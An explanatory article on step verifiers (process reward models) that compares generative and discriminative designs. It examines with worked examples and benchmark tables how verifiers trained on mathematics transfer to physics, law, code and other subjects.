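# How generative and discriminative step verifiers transfer across subjects

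## What step verifiers do and what transfer across subjects means

A step verifier is a language model trained to judge the individual steps of another language model's written reasoning. Machine-learning papers usually call it a process reward model, or PRM. Large language models work through problems in mathematics, science or law by writing out their reasoning before they answer, and one wrong step can invalidate everything after it. Developers use a verifier's judgements to pick the best of several attempts at a problem, to guide a search while the solution is still being written, or to reward sound reasoning when training the model that writes the solutions.

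Step verifiers come in two main designs. A discriminative verifier reads a solution and outputs scores without explanation, while a generative verifier writes out a check in prose and then gives a verdict. Both have been trained mostly on mathematics, and Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *VersaPRM* that researchers had hardly studied how well this training transfers to other fields. Whether it does, and whether generative verifiers transfer better than discriminative ones, matters for verifying a model's reasoning in medicine or law, where expert labels for training are expensive.

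### One wrong step and two verifiers

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, give an example from a collection of grade-school word problems. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes streaming services instead. Netflix costs him $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he saves 20% by bundling them. How much does he save overall? A language model's solution runs, in substance, as follows:

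1. Tim pays $60 for cable.
2. Netflix costs $10.
3. The bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus costs $10 × 80% = $8.
4. The new services cost $10 + $8 = $18.
5. Tim saves $60 − $18 = $42.

Step 3 is wrong because it doesn't account for the word "each". Two services at $10 each cost $20, the discount lowers that to $16, and Tim saves $34.

The discriminative verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999 out of 1. The generative verifier went through the solution line by line, marked the third step as incorrect, wrote out the calculation that leads to $16, and ended with the verdict "No". Its score was 0.0015, which is the probability the model assigns to the word "Yes" at the end of its check, averaged over separately sampled checks (32 by default). This hand-picked case shows how the two outputs differ, but it is little evidence of how often the verifiers disagree like this.

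Both scores apply to the solution as a whole. A discriminative step verifier would return a number for each step, such as 0.98, 0.97 and 0.04 for three steps. A generative step verifier writes a label for each step as it goes. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained verifier that writes a long commentary, called a verification chain. It restates each step, recalculates it, sometimes expresses doubt about its own check, and then marks the step "correct" or "incorrect".

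### Steps, labels and kinds of verifier

The solver is the model that wrote the solution. Developers make the verifier by further training a base model, which has already learned from an enormous amount of text.

What counts as a step is a matter of convention. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) splits a solution wherever the solver leaves a blank line. But some solvers leave a blank line after every short remark, while others put several inferences in one block. For this reason, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a separate language model to divide the solutions again before human experts looked at them.

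A step label records whether one step of a solution is correct, while an outcome label records only whether the final answer matches the reference answer. A solution with *T* steps has *T* step labels and one outcome label, each 0 or 1. Outcome labels take almost no effort to produce wherever an answer key exists, but step labels need human annotators or a fairly elaborate automatic procedure.

The two kinds of label can disagree. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) imagines a solver who is given the equation 2*x* + 4 = 10, claims that *x* must be half of 10, which is 5, then subtracts 2 and concludes that *x* = 3. The answer is right even though the reasoning is nonsense. Such cases are common on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues asked experts to examine solutions with correct final answers. The experts found at least one wrong step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems,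 18.8% for problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of olympiad-level problems.

Labelling usually stops at the first error. If a solver miscalculates *x* as 2 instead of 3, and every later line follows validly from *x* = 2, it is unclear whether those later lines are "correct". Zheng and colleagues therefore ask only for the earliest mistake.

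An outcome verifier is trained only on outcome labels and gives one judgement on the whole solution, although it reads all the steps. Both outcome and step verifiers can be discriminative or generative, which makes four combinations. Both verifiers in the streaming example are strictly outcome verifiers, even though the generative one comments on steps. A prompted judge, which papers often call "LLM-as-a-judge", is a general language model that is instructed to check a solution but has not been trained to do so. Prompted judges are important for studying transfer because they show what the base model can do before verification training.

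### How a verifier selects an answer

Most tests of verifiers measure whether they help choose a correct answer from several attempts. In best-of-*N*, the solver writes *N* solutions and the system keeps the one with the highest verifier score. In weighted majority voting, the system adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Because a step verifier scores each step separately, the system must first combine each solution's step scores into one number, for instance by taking the lowest.

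Imagine five attempts at Tim's problem, with invented scores:

| Solution | Final answer | Verifier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | $42 | 0.95 |
| B | $42 | 0.20 |
| C | $42 | 0.15 |
| D | $34 | 0.80 |
| E | $34 | 0.70 |

Plain majority voting, which ignores the verifier, picks $42 by three votes to two. Best-of-*N* also picks $42, because solution A has the highest single score. Weighted majority voting picks the right answer, $34, which has a total score of 1.50 against 1.30 for $42. The verifier was right about four of the five solutions, and only weighted majority voting could use those four scores to outweigh the error.

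Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tried weighted voting with their own step verifier and saw no noticeable improvement over best-of-*N*. If a useless verifier gives every solution the same score, weighted voting becomes plain majority voting, while best-of-*N* picks a solution at random. A modest gain over majority voting is therefore informative about the verifier, but a respectable accuracy under weighted voting may be due nearly entirely to the solver's own consensus. Readers also need to check which method produced a reported figure. Khalifa and colleagues present most of their selection results under the heading "best-of-N" but use the weighted vote for all of them except those on one set of competition problems.

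### How researchers score error detection

Where human step labels exist, researchers can ask directly whether the verifier finds the mistake. The usual measure is F1, which on ProcessBench has a particular meaning. Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names exactly the first wrong step, and *b* the share of flawless solutions that it accepts in full. Then

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

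F1 is the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on flawless ones, so it is low if either accuracy is low. A verifier that finds the error in 60% of flawed solutions and accepts 90% of flawless ones has an F1 of 72%. One that approves everything scores 100% on the flawless solutions and 0% on the flawed ones, so its F1 is 0%. A discriminative verifier outputs scores rather than text, so researchers treat the first step that scores below a threshold as the error it has found. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), which uses the benchmark, sets that threshold at 0.5.

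Lee and colleagues also report F1 scores on ProcessBench, but they score the verdict on the whole solution, which a verifier can get right while placing the error in the wrong step. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of Zheng and colleagues.

Finding errors and selecting answers are only moderately related abilities. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), cites a correlation of about 0.52 between ProcessBench scores and best-of-*N* results.

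### The datasets

PRM800K is the standard training set for step verifiers. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to label about 800,000 solution steps as positive, negative or neutral. The steps come from 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems. The solutions are not a random sample, because the team deliberately favoured wrong ones that its current verifier had rated highly, since the verifier could learn the most from them.

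ProcessBench is the standard test of error detection. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve solvers to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad level, and experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first error in each. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only when three annotators agreed, discarding about 30%, so the benchmark is probably somewhat tidier than real mathematical argument.

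Most of the evidence from outside mathematics comes from MMLU-Pro. Its college-level questions have up to ten answer options and fall into fourteen categories: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, engineering, computer science, economics, business, law, health, psychology, philosophy, history and "other".

GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, also multiple-choice. Khalifa and colleagues use its 86 physics questions, so a single question changes the accuracy by more than a percentage point. They also use 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Lee and colleagues train verifiers on MMLU-Pro and also test them on MedQA, which covers medicine, and LEXam, which covers law.

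Of these seven, only PRM800K and ProcessBench have human step labels, and both cover only mathematics. In law or medicine, researchers mostly measure whether the verifier helped choose the right final answer, which is weaker evidence about whether it found the faulty step.

### Three ways to leave familiar ground

Liu and colleagues distinguish three changes that can make a verifier less accurate: a different solution style, different questions within the same subject, and a different subject.

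Solution style depends on the model that writes the solution. Llama models tend to write a few well-structured steps, while Qwen models write at greater length and with more visible rethinking, so a verifier trained only on Qwen's solutions may misjudge Llama's. Small changes in wording can also lower a verifier's accuracy. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which randomly substituting words in the responses, while leaving the questions unchanged, cut a verifier's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%.

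Questions can become harder while the subject stays the same. Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers on grade-school problems only, then tested them on a competition problem about the equation of a line. The solver had simplified −1 + 3(*x* − 8)/2 to 3*x*/2 − 23/2, but the constant should be −13. The discriminative verifier scored the solution at 0.827. The generative verifier found the error, but its score, averaged over sampled checks, was 0.438, so a fair portion of those checks must have missed the error or left room for doubt.

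Transfer across subjects is about how well a verifier works when only the subject changes, for example from mathematics to physics or law. The effect of that change is hard to isolate. When Khalifa and colleagues moved from PRM800K to GPQA-Diamond, the subject changed from mathematics to physics, the solver changed from a relative of GPT-4 to a Qwen model, and the questions rose to doctoral level. Two verifiers can still be compared reasonably well if they score the same physics solutions. But if one of them does worse on physics than it did on mathematics, the change of subject is only one possible cause.

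Zeng and colleagues come closer to a clean comparison, because the same Llama model wrote the solutions in every MMLU-Pro subject. Difficulty still varies widely between subjects. Majority voting over that model's answers, without a verifier, was right on 75.4% of the biology questions and 35.9% of the law questions.

### What "out-of-domain" leaves out

Researchers call a test out-of-domain when its subject was absent from the data used to train the model as a verifier. If the base model is a modern language model, its earlier training data almost always included text on that subject.

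In an early test, Lightman and colleagues took a verifier trained on labelled MATH solutions and applied it to recent Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take at the end of secondary school. With 100 solutions per question, it selected the right answer to 80.0% of the chemistry questions, against 71.7% for majority voting. In physics it reached 86.7% against 82.2%, a difference of two questions out of 45. The exams appeared after OpenAI had compiled the base model's pretraining data, so the model could not have memorised the questions. But the base model was GPT-4, which had certainly been trained on a great deal of chemistry and physics. The results could therefore reflect either a skill carried over from the verifier's training in mathematics or subject knowledge that GPT-4 already had.

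### Two hypotheses and their predictions

One view is that checking is a general skill, which involves restating a claim, recalculating what can be recalculated, comparing the claim with earlier steps, and looking for missing conditions. These habits are not specific to mathematics, so a model that learns them from mathematical examples could apply them to a legal argument. The other view is that a verifier relies on knowledge from its base model, and recognises a false step when that model has already learned the relevant facts.

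A legal example shows the difference between checking skill and subject knowledge. Suppose a solution correctly says that a claimant has six years to sue but miscounts the deadline. A checker with good habits and no legal education can catch that error. Now suppose the solution counts correctly but gives the period as six years when the statute says three. The checker will not find this error unless it knows the statute, however carefully it rereads the argument.

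If checking is a general skill, training a verifier on mathematics should improve its verification in law beyond what the untrained base model manages. Testing this requires comparing the trained verifier with a prompted judge that uses the same base model, on the same legal solutions. The literature often compares generative and discriminative verifiers, but that comparison cannot settle the question. The generative verifier might do better in law simply because writing lets it use legal knowledge already in its base model.

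If a verifier inherits its performance from its base model, it should do well only in subjects where the base model can answer the questions itself. A base model with more knowledge of the subject should then help more than extra training in verification. The verifier should also inherit the base model's errors and accept solutions that rest on a misconception the base model has. Liu and colleagues found that models which solve problems well also tend to judge solutions well, but they tested only prompted models, and only in mathematics and programming.

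Both views can be partly right. For example, mathematical training might help a verifier catch the miscounted deadline but not the misquoted statute. The trained verifier could also score higher without being better at spotting mistakes. Khalifa and colleagues found that prompted judges often fail to deliver a usable verdict because they loop, run out of space, or start solving the problem from scratch. Training that only teaches a model to finish its check in the required format would therefore raise its score in law and in every other subject.

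## Discriminative step verifiers outside mathematics

Discriminative step verifiers trained on mathematics noticeably help a solver in physics and chemistry but give almost no help in law, history or philosophy. Further training on solutions from many subjects closes much of that gap. Programming looks like an exception, since a verifier trained on mathematics did as well there as one trained on code.

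### From a written step to a probability

As a language model reads a text, it computes an internal state at each point, a long list of numbers that depends on everything up to that point and nothing after it. Normally an output layer turns this state into a prediction of the next word. In a discriminative verifier, a small classifier called the head turns the state at the end of each step into a score instead. For a problem *x* and steps *s*₁ to *s*ₜ, *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) writes the score as

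*p*ₜ = σ(*f*(*x*, *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ)),

where *f* stands for the model together with its head, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The score for step 3 cannot depend on step 4, so a single run of the solution through the network, known as a forward pass, produces the scores for all the steps.

The head can be as simple as the model's ordinary output layer, which Zeng and colleagues keep. They insert four line breaks after every step, compare how strongly the model predicts a plus sign versus a minus sign at that point, and convert the difference into a probability that the step is correct.

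Training adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called binary cross-entropy. Let *y*ₜ be 1 if step *t* is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let *m* be the position of the first wrong step, or of the last step if there is no error. The loss for one solution is then

*L* = −(1/*m*) Σ [*y*ₜ log *p*ₜ + (1 − *y*ₜ) log(1 − *p*ₜ)], summed over *t* = 1, …, *m*.

Suppose a verifier gives four steps the scores 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.90, and the third step is the first wrong one. The first two steps add 0.02 and 0.05 to the sum, and the third adds −log 0.60, or 0.51, for an average of 0.19 over the three steps. If the verifier had given the wrong step 0.90, that step would have added 2.30. The fourth step is not counted, because Zeng and colleagues discard everything after the first error. *ContextPRM* (2025), which reuses their training solutions, instead labels every step after the first error as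 wrong.

The system can rank the solution by the minimum of these four scores (0.40), their mean (0.81) or the last score (0.90). Only the minimum marks this solution as doubtful. The mean dilutes a single bad step, especially in a long solution. The last score is also less reliable under this kind of training, because the verifier never receives labels for steps that come after an error. Zeng and colleagues tried all three on MMLU-Pro and used the minimum for their main results because it improved the solver's answers most.

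### Mathematical training across fourteen subjects

Zeng and colleagues drew 150 questions from each of the fourteen MMLU-Pro subjects and removed 41 duplicates, which left 145 questions in law and 127 in biology. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, wrote 128 solutions to each question. The results for each subject use only 16 of these solutions per question. They show the accuracy of plain majority voting and how many percentage points weighted majority voting adds with each verifier.

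Three of the verifiers are worth comparing across all the subjects. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM was trained on PRM800K, starting from a 7-billion-parameter base model specialised in mathematics. (It is not the later and stronger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) evaluates.) LlamaPRM800K was trained on the same data, but its base model is the general-purpose Llama that also served as the solver. VersaPRM is LlamaPRM800K trained further on solutions from all fourteen subjects.

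| Subject | Majority voting (%) | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM | LlamaPRM800K | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +4.80 | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +2.94 | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +2.00 | +1.80 | +7.46 |
| Business | 61.34 | +1.68 | +1.28 | +3.16 |
| Engineering | 51.67 | +1.46 | +0.60 | +3.60 |
| Psychology | 61.60 | +0.67 | +0.27 | +2.93 |
| Other | 55.53 | +0.54 | +1.54 | +3.47 |
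| Economics | 62.00 | +0.53 | +0.40 | +2.27 |
| Law | 35.93 | +0.35 | +0.97 | +7.93 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | +0.34 | +0.47 | +4.30 |
| Computer science | 55.80 | +0.33 | +0.60 | +2.80 |
| Biology | 75.38 | +0.31 | +1.00 | +4.62 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.20 | +0.67 | +1.47 |
| Health | 63.36 | +0.14 | +1.14 | +2.14 |

The smallest gains are best read as zero. Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM's gain of 4.80 points in mathematics amounts to about seven questions out of 150, and its gain of 2.94 points in physics to about four. Its 0.35-point gain in law is half a question out of 145, a fraction that is possible because the team probably averaged over several random draws of 16 solutions. This table is therefore not good evidence that the verifier transfers better to law than to history.

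Best-of-*N* is a stricter test because the solver's majority answer cannot make up for uninformative scores. With it, the open-source mathematics verifiers did no better than plain majority voting, even in chemistry, computer science, engineering and physics, the four subjects that Zeng and colleagues class as adjacent to mathematics.

A small gain could also mean that there was little to gain, for instance because the solver makes the same mistake in nearly all of its attempts. VersaPRM's results help separate the two cases. In law, it gained 7.93 points from the same solutions, so better answers were available and the mathematics verifiers missed them. In history, it gained only 1.47 points, so the mathematics verifiers' failure there is much weaker evidence of poor transfer.

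The abstract of Zeng and colleagues' VersaPRM paper, repeated in its conference record, gives gains in law of 7.9 points for VersaPRM and 1.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. In the detailed results, the gains are 7.93 and 0.35, both with 16 solutions per question, so the gap between the two verifiers is larger than the abstract suggests. The 1.3 was most likely copied from the wrong column, because Math-Shepherd, a different verifier trained on automatically labelled mathematics, gained 1.31 points.

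### What multi-domain training changed

To build VersaPRM's training set, the team sampled another 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions, up to 500 per subject, and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 solutions to each. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, was given the correct answers and looked for the first bad step in each solution. After filtering, 84,098 solutions remained, of which 47,163 contained an error. The team checked 90 solutions by hand and estimated that about three quarters of the labels were right.

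VersaPRM's gain of 7.93 points in law is not transfer, because its training data included law questions from the same collection, answered by the same solver, though not the test questions. The result shows that a classifier head can learn to judge legal solutions from legal examples.

LlamaPRM800K is the fairest comparison for VersaPRM because the two differ only in VersaPRM's additional training. That training raised the gain in law from 0.97 to 7.93 points and the average gain outside mathematics from 1.10 to 3.68 points. The gain in mathematics also rose, from 3.00 to 6.47 points, so further training can improve verifiers trained on PRM800K even in mathematics, or at least on multiple-choice questions.

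Zeng and colleagues tested whether familiarity with the MMLU-Pro format and this solver's writing style could explain VersaPRM's results. They trained two more verifiers on equally large parts of their data, one containing only mathematics and the other a random mix of subjects. The verifier trained on mixed data did better outside mathematics and slightly better within it. Familiarity with the format cannot explain this difference, because both training sets used the same question format and solver.

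Zeng and colleagues also tried two other starting models. When they skipped PRM800K and trained directly from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the verifier was worse in mathematics but about as good in other subjects. They take this to suggest that earlier exposure to mathematics helps a verifier use multi-domain data. For the other subjects, though, the result suggests the opposite, since hundreds of thousands of human labels on mathematical steps added little or nothing once the verifier had examples from those subjects. When they started from a mathematics-specialised Qwen verifier instead, the result performed worse than VersaPRM. They attribute this to Qwen's more limited general knowledge, which is plausible, but the two base models differ in many other ways.

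The advantage of multi-domain training also held with other solvers. The pattern was similar when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct generated the solutions. VersaPRM still improved slightly on majority voting when DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, answered law questions with 16 solutions per question.

A step verifier can help choose better answers without reliably locating the faulty step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) reports on a verifier built from Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and trained on the step labels in VersaPRM's data. In held-out data, it identified the first wrong step in 77.1% of flawed solutions but accepted only 36.4% of flawless ones, for an F1 of 49.5%. Some of those false alarms may be real errors that the automatic labels missed. A verifier that rejects most correct solutions can still be useful in a vote if it scores incorrect ones even lower, but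 it would be a poor guide to where a legal argument goes wrong.

### Mathematics-trained verifiers on code

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about transfer. They built two discriminative verifiers from Qwen2.5-72B, a general model about nine times the size of VersaPRM's base model. They trained the mathematics verifier on PRM800K and the Math-Shepherd data, keeping only the steps on which several language models agreed. They trained the code verifier on programming solutions that language models had written and labelled.

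Both verifiers then picked programs on four coding benchmarks by best-of-*N*. Two Qwen coding models and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, wrote the programs. An earlier version by Chen and colleagues reports eight solutions per problem for the Qwen coders and four for QwQ, but the conference version omits these numbers. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Solver | Selection | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
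|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | majority voting | 81.5 | 73.7 | 15.6 | 50.7 |
| | mathematics verifier | 86.0 | 77.3 | 22.6 | 54.2 |
| | code verifier | 84.2 | 78.6 | 18.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | majority voting | 85.8 | 77.6 | 28.2 | 59.4 |
| | mathematics verifier | 91.5 | 78.8 | 30.3 | 60.1 |
| | code verifier | 89.0 | 78.4 | 29.7 | 60.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | majority voting | 86.8 | 76.0 | 40.1 | 54.6 |
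| | mathematics verifier | 89.6 | 76.2 | 41.9 | 54.2 |
| | code verifier | 86.0 | 79.6 | 41.9 | 53.1 |

The mathematics verifier did better than the code verifier in eight of the twelve comparisons, worse in two and equally well in two. It beat majority voting by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 1.8 for the code verifier. The reported average improvement of 4% from the mathematics verifier is closer to its margin over a single attempt than to its margin over majority voting. Many of the differences between the two verifiers are small. With the 32-billion-parameter coder, for example, the 2.5-point difference on HumanEval+ is four of 164 problems. With QwQ on BigCodeBench, both verifiers chose worse programs than majority voting did.

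"Comparable" is a fair description of these numbers, but they do not show that training on mathematics taught the verifier to check code. The code verifier may have been easy to match, because its labels came from a language model, while the mathematics labels came partly from people and were filtered. Majority voting is also a weak baseline for programs, since two correct programs rarely match line for line. Most importantly, Chen and colleagues do not report how well Qwen2.5-72B chooses programs without verification training, so the skill could have come from code in the model's earlier training data.

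Their comparison of search methods covers only mathematics. Beam search keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions after each step and extends only those. Monte Carlo tree search also works step by step, but divides its effort between branches that have scored well and branches it has hardly tried. For a given number of generated solutions, Monte Carlo tree search was the most accurate, followed by beam search, best-of-*N* and majority voting. When time was short, best-of-*N* did best. For other subjects, Zeng and colleagues ran beam search and Monte Carlo tree search across MMLU-Pro. Monte Carlo tree search again did better than beam search, and both methods worked better with VersaPRM than with LlamaPRM800K.

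### Do verifiers prefer similar reasoning?

Chen and colleagues offer a further piece of evidence, about the solutions their mathematics verifier selected. They passed each solution through a reference model and, for every weight θ in that model, computed

*A* = |θ · ∂*F*/∂θ|,

the size of the weight multiplied by the rate at which the model's output *F* changes with it. This approximates how much the output would change if the weight were set to zero. The full list of these values serves as a fingerprint of the solution, and two solutions count as similar if their fingerprints point in similar directions.

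Unselected mathematics and code solutions had a similarity of 26.75. This rose to 29.07 when the verifier selected only the mathematics solutions, 29.42 when it selected only the code solutions, and 30.95 when it selected both. The verifier thus tends to choose solutions that resemble each other across the two subjects, and Chen and colleagues infer that it responds to general patterns of reasoning. They also give an example in which the verifier assigns higher scores to passages where the solver reconsiders its work.

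The measurement compares solutions without examining how the verifier scores them, so the result may be less favourable to the verifier than it appears. Correct solutions might resemble each other more than incorrect ones do, however they are selected, and so might solutions of similar length or layout. A comparison with randomly chosen correct solutions would help rule this out, but Chen and colleagues do not report one. If the verifier rewards the appearance of careful reconsideration, that preference will transfer quite easily from mathematics to code, but it will also lead the verifier to favour carefully worded legal errors.

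### Why the gains shrink

The most obvious explanation for the pattern in MMLU-Pro is that physics and code share quantitative structure with mathematics. Physics solutions involve rearranging equations and multiplying numbers, and PRM800K contains thousands of incorrect steps of this kind for a verifier to train on. The order of the subjects fits this explanation reasonably well, including the respectable gain in business, where many questions involve calculation. Computer science fits badly, with a gain of only 0.33 points for Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM. However, this evidence is a correlation across fourteen subjects that also differ in difficulty and in how the solver fails. A direct test would sort the questions within one subject by how much calculation they need and compare the gains. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues ran such a test.

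Another possibility is that the head learns surface features of mathematical solutions, such as the layout of a derivation or the phrases that tend to precede an error. Researchers have tested parts of this idea. The experiment with equal amounts of mathematics and mixed data rules out question format as the main cause of VersaPRM's improvement. *ContextPRM* used another model to relabel VersaPRM's training solutions for whether each step follows sensibly from the one before, and showed the verifier only the question, the previous step and the current step. In the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, this verifier gained 6.5 points over majority voting, against 2.2 for VersaPRM in the same test. (Zeng and colleagues' own figure for VersaPRM in those subjects is 3.3, with 16 solutions per question. The test set holds 128 per question, so the two papers may have used different numbers.)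 The new labels alone added 0.8 points to VersaPRM's result and the restricted view alone added 1.1, while the combination added 4.3. In mathematics, the combination lowered the result by 2.2 points.

*ContextPRM* also trained verifiers on one subject at a time. The average gain across subjects was 3.6 points from training on psychology, 3.4 from philosophy, 1.7 from physics and 1.2 from history. *ContextPRM* concludes that training on subjects rich in logical argument transfers better than training on subjects rich in facts. However, the subsets were not all the same size, and physics may have had less to add because every verifier had already trained on PRM800K.

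Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, obtained a similar benefit from data that contain no subject knowledge. They generated nearly a million steps in planning puzzles, such as block stacking and the Tower of Hanoi, and used planning software to grade each move from 0 (impossible) to 1 (optimal). Adding these steps to PRM800K and the Math-Shepherd data improved the verifiers substantially, especially on non-mathematical benchmarks. Missing facts therefore cannot be the only reason mathematics verifiers do poorly in other subjects. Formal data alone do not seem to be enough, though. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), a verifier trained on 20,000 synthetic symbolic examples reached an average F1 of only 19.2% on ProcessBench, up from 4.1% for its base model.

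None of these experiments completely isolates the effect of surface features. A test that did would rewrite mathematical solutions as plain prose, or legal ones as numbered derivations, without changing which steps are valid, and check whether the scores change.

The remaining explanation is that a discriminative verifier must judge each step in a single forward pass through a fixed number of layers. It cannot write down an intermediate result and build on it. This might matter much more for an unfamiliar claim that takes some working out than for a familiar kind of step.

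VersaPRM judges legal solutions far better than LlamaPRM800K, which has the same architecture, so scoring steps in a single pass does not by itself prevent a verifier from working outside mathematics. *ContextPRM* gives a smaller example, a question about which vitamin the body needs to break down fatty acids by beta-oxidation. The answer is riboflavin, but the second step of the solution claims that biotin is crucial. VersaPRM scored that step at 0.98 and the *ContextPRM* verifier scored it at 0.01. Nothing in the question contradicts the claim, so rejecting it takes some knowledge of biochemistry. Both verifiers were trained from the same Llama model. Unless the low score was luck, that model already contained the relevant fact, and only one of the two kinds of training enabled the verifier to use it in a single pass.

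Larger networks seem to help most on questions that require broad knowledge. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, replacing a 7-billion-parameter verifier with a 72-billion-parameter one raised best-of-*N* accuracy by 0.7 points on MATH and by 6.6 points on the science and technology questions of MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. But a larger network both stores more facts and performs more computation in each pass, and either could explain this result. To test whether discriminative verifiers are limited by having to score steps without first writing out their reasoning, researchers need to compare them with a generative verifier that has the same base model and training labels and scores the same solutions.

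## How generative step verifiers write and score a check

Generative verifiers trained to write out their reasoning date from 2024. Before then, developers who wanted a trained verifier usually added a classifier head to a language model, and those who wanted a written critique prompted a general model without training it. Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a verifier to write the critique by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), which is also how language models learn to write.

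### Verification as next-token prediction

In the simplest version, the verifier writes only its verdict. It reads the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and is trained to answer "Yes" for correct solutions and "No" for wrong ones. The score is the probability it gives to "Yes". This version did about as well as a discriminative verifier, or slightly better. The two designs barely differ, since the model still has to judge the solution in a single forward pass, much as Zeng and colleagues' verifier does with its plus and minus signs.

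The larger gain came from writing a check first, and Zhang and colleagues needed many example checks to train a verifier to do this. A program could write them for puzzles such as sorting a list of words, but for grade-school mathematics they used Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general language model. Keeping only the checks that end in the right verdict is a weak filter, because a worthless check still has an even chance of reaching it. They therefore gave Gemini a reference solution with the right answer, which made mistakes easier to point out, and left the reference out when they trained the verifier. Providing the reference helped considerably, as did training on several checks of each solution.

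They also mixed correct solutions into the training data, so that the verifier learned to solve problems as well as check them. A moderate number of solutions improved its verification, but too many made it worse. The improvement suggests that checking draws on the ability to solve.

Best-of-*N* with a 9-billion-parameter verifier trained on grade-school problems raised the share of such problems solved from 73% to 93.4%, and the share of MATH problems from 28% to 44.6%. The lead over a discriminative verifier was smaller on MMLU's mathematics questions, at 0.5 points for elementary mathematics and 3.5 for abstract algebra. All of these verifiers learned from outcome labels, so their training never tested whether a comment on a particular step was right. Zhang and colleagues named step labels and reinforcement learning as promising additions, and other teams soon tried both.

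### ThinkPRM's thousand checks

Khalifa and colleagues built ThinkPRM, which checks a solution step by step. Its four base models already reasoned at length before answering. Three are Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and the fourth is QwQ-32B-Preview.

QwQ-32B-Preview also wrote the training examples. It received problems and solutions from PRM800K, with instructions to criticise each step, mark it "correct" or "incorrect", and stop at the first wrong one. Khalifa and colleagues sampled four verification chains per solution and kept a chain only if

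- it contained a readable verdict for every step it had to judge,
- every verdict matched the human label, and
- it was no longer than 4,096 tokens.

The length limit excludes chains that ramble or loop. The team stopped at 1,000 chains, 486 for correct solutions and 514 for incorrect ones. The chains average about 1,000 tokens each and contain 8,099 step labels in total, 92.3% of them "correct". Training the 14-billion-parameter model further (fine-tuning) to reproduce these chains token by token took an hour and a half on a single processor. Khalifa and colleagues published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

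Khalifa and colleagues call this approach rejection sampling fine-tuning. The filter checks only the verdicts, so a chain that rejects the right step for a bad reason still passes. Even so, matching the verdict on every step by luck is much harder than matching one overall verdict. A chain with random 50/50 verdicts on eight steps would have a 1 in 256 chance of passing. The filter is far weaker for flawless solutions, because a chain that marks every step as correct without any real checking will always pass.

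Khalifa and colleagues tested whether step labels help by filtering a larger pool of chains in two ways. Filtering by step labels left 65,000 chains, while a looser filter, which compared only the last verdict with the correctness of the final answer, left 128,000. The 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained on the step-filtered set was clearly better at guiding beam search on MATH problems. This is a problem for law and medicine, which have many answer keys but few step labels. Adding more mathematical chains doesn't solve it, because going from 1,000 chains to 65,000 improved results in mathematics but lowered them somewhat in other subjects.

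### From a written check to a score

When ThinkPRM has finished its chain, the system appends the question "Is the solution correct?" and reads off the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next token. With *M* chains for the same solution, the score is

*r* = (1/*M*) Σ *P*ᵢ(yes) / (*P*ᵢ(yes) + *P*ᵢ(no)), summed over *i* = 1, …, *M*.

The division removes whatever probability the model gives to other tokens. Suppose three chains check one solution, with these invented probabilities:

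| Chain | *P*(yes) | *P*(no) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, finds no error | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 2, rejects step 3 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 3, finds no error | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The solution's score is (0.95 + 0.04 + 0.90)/3 = 0.63. A plain vote among the chains would give 0.67, so the formula gives nearly the same result as counting votes when each chain's score is near 0 or 1.

This number is a score for the whole solution. The step verdicts influence it only because the model reads its own chain before answering the last question, and that answer can contradict them.

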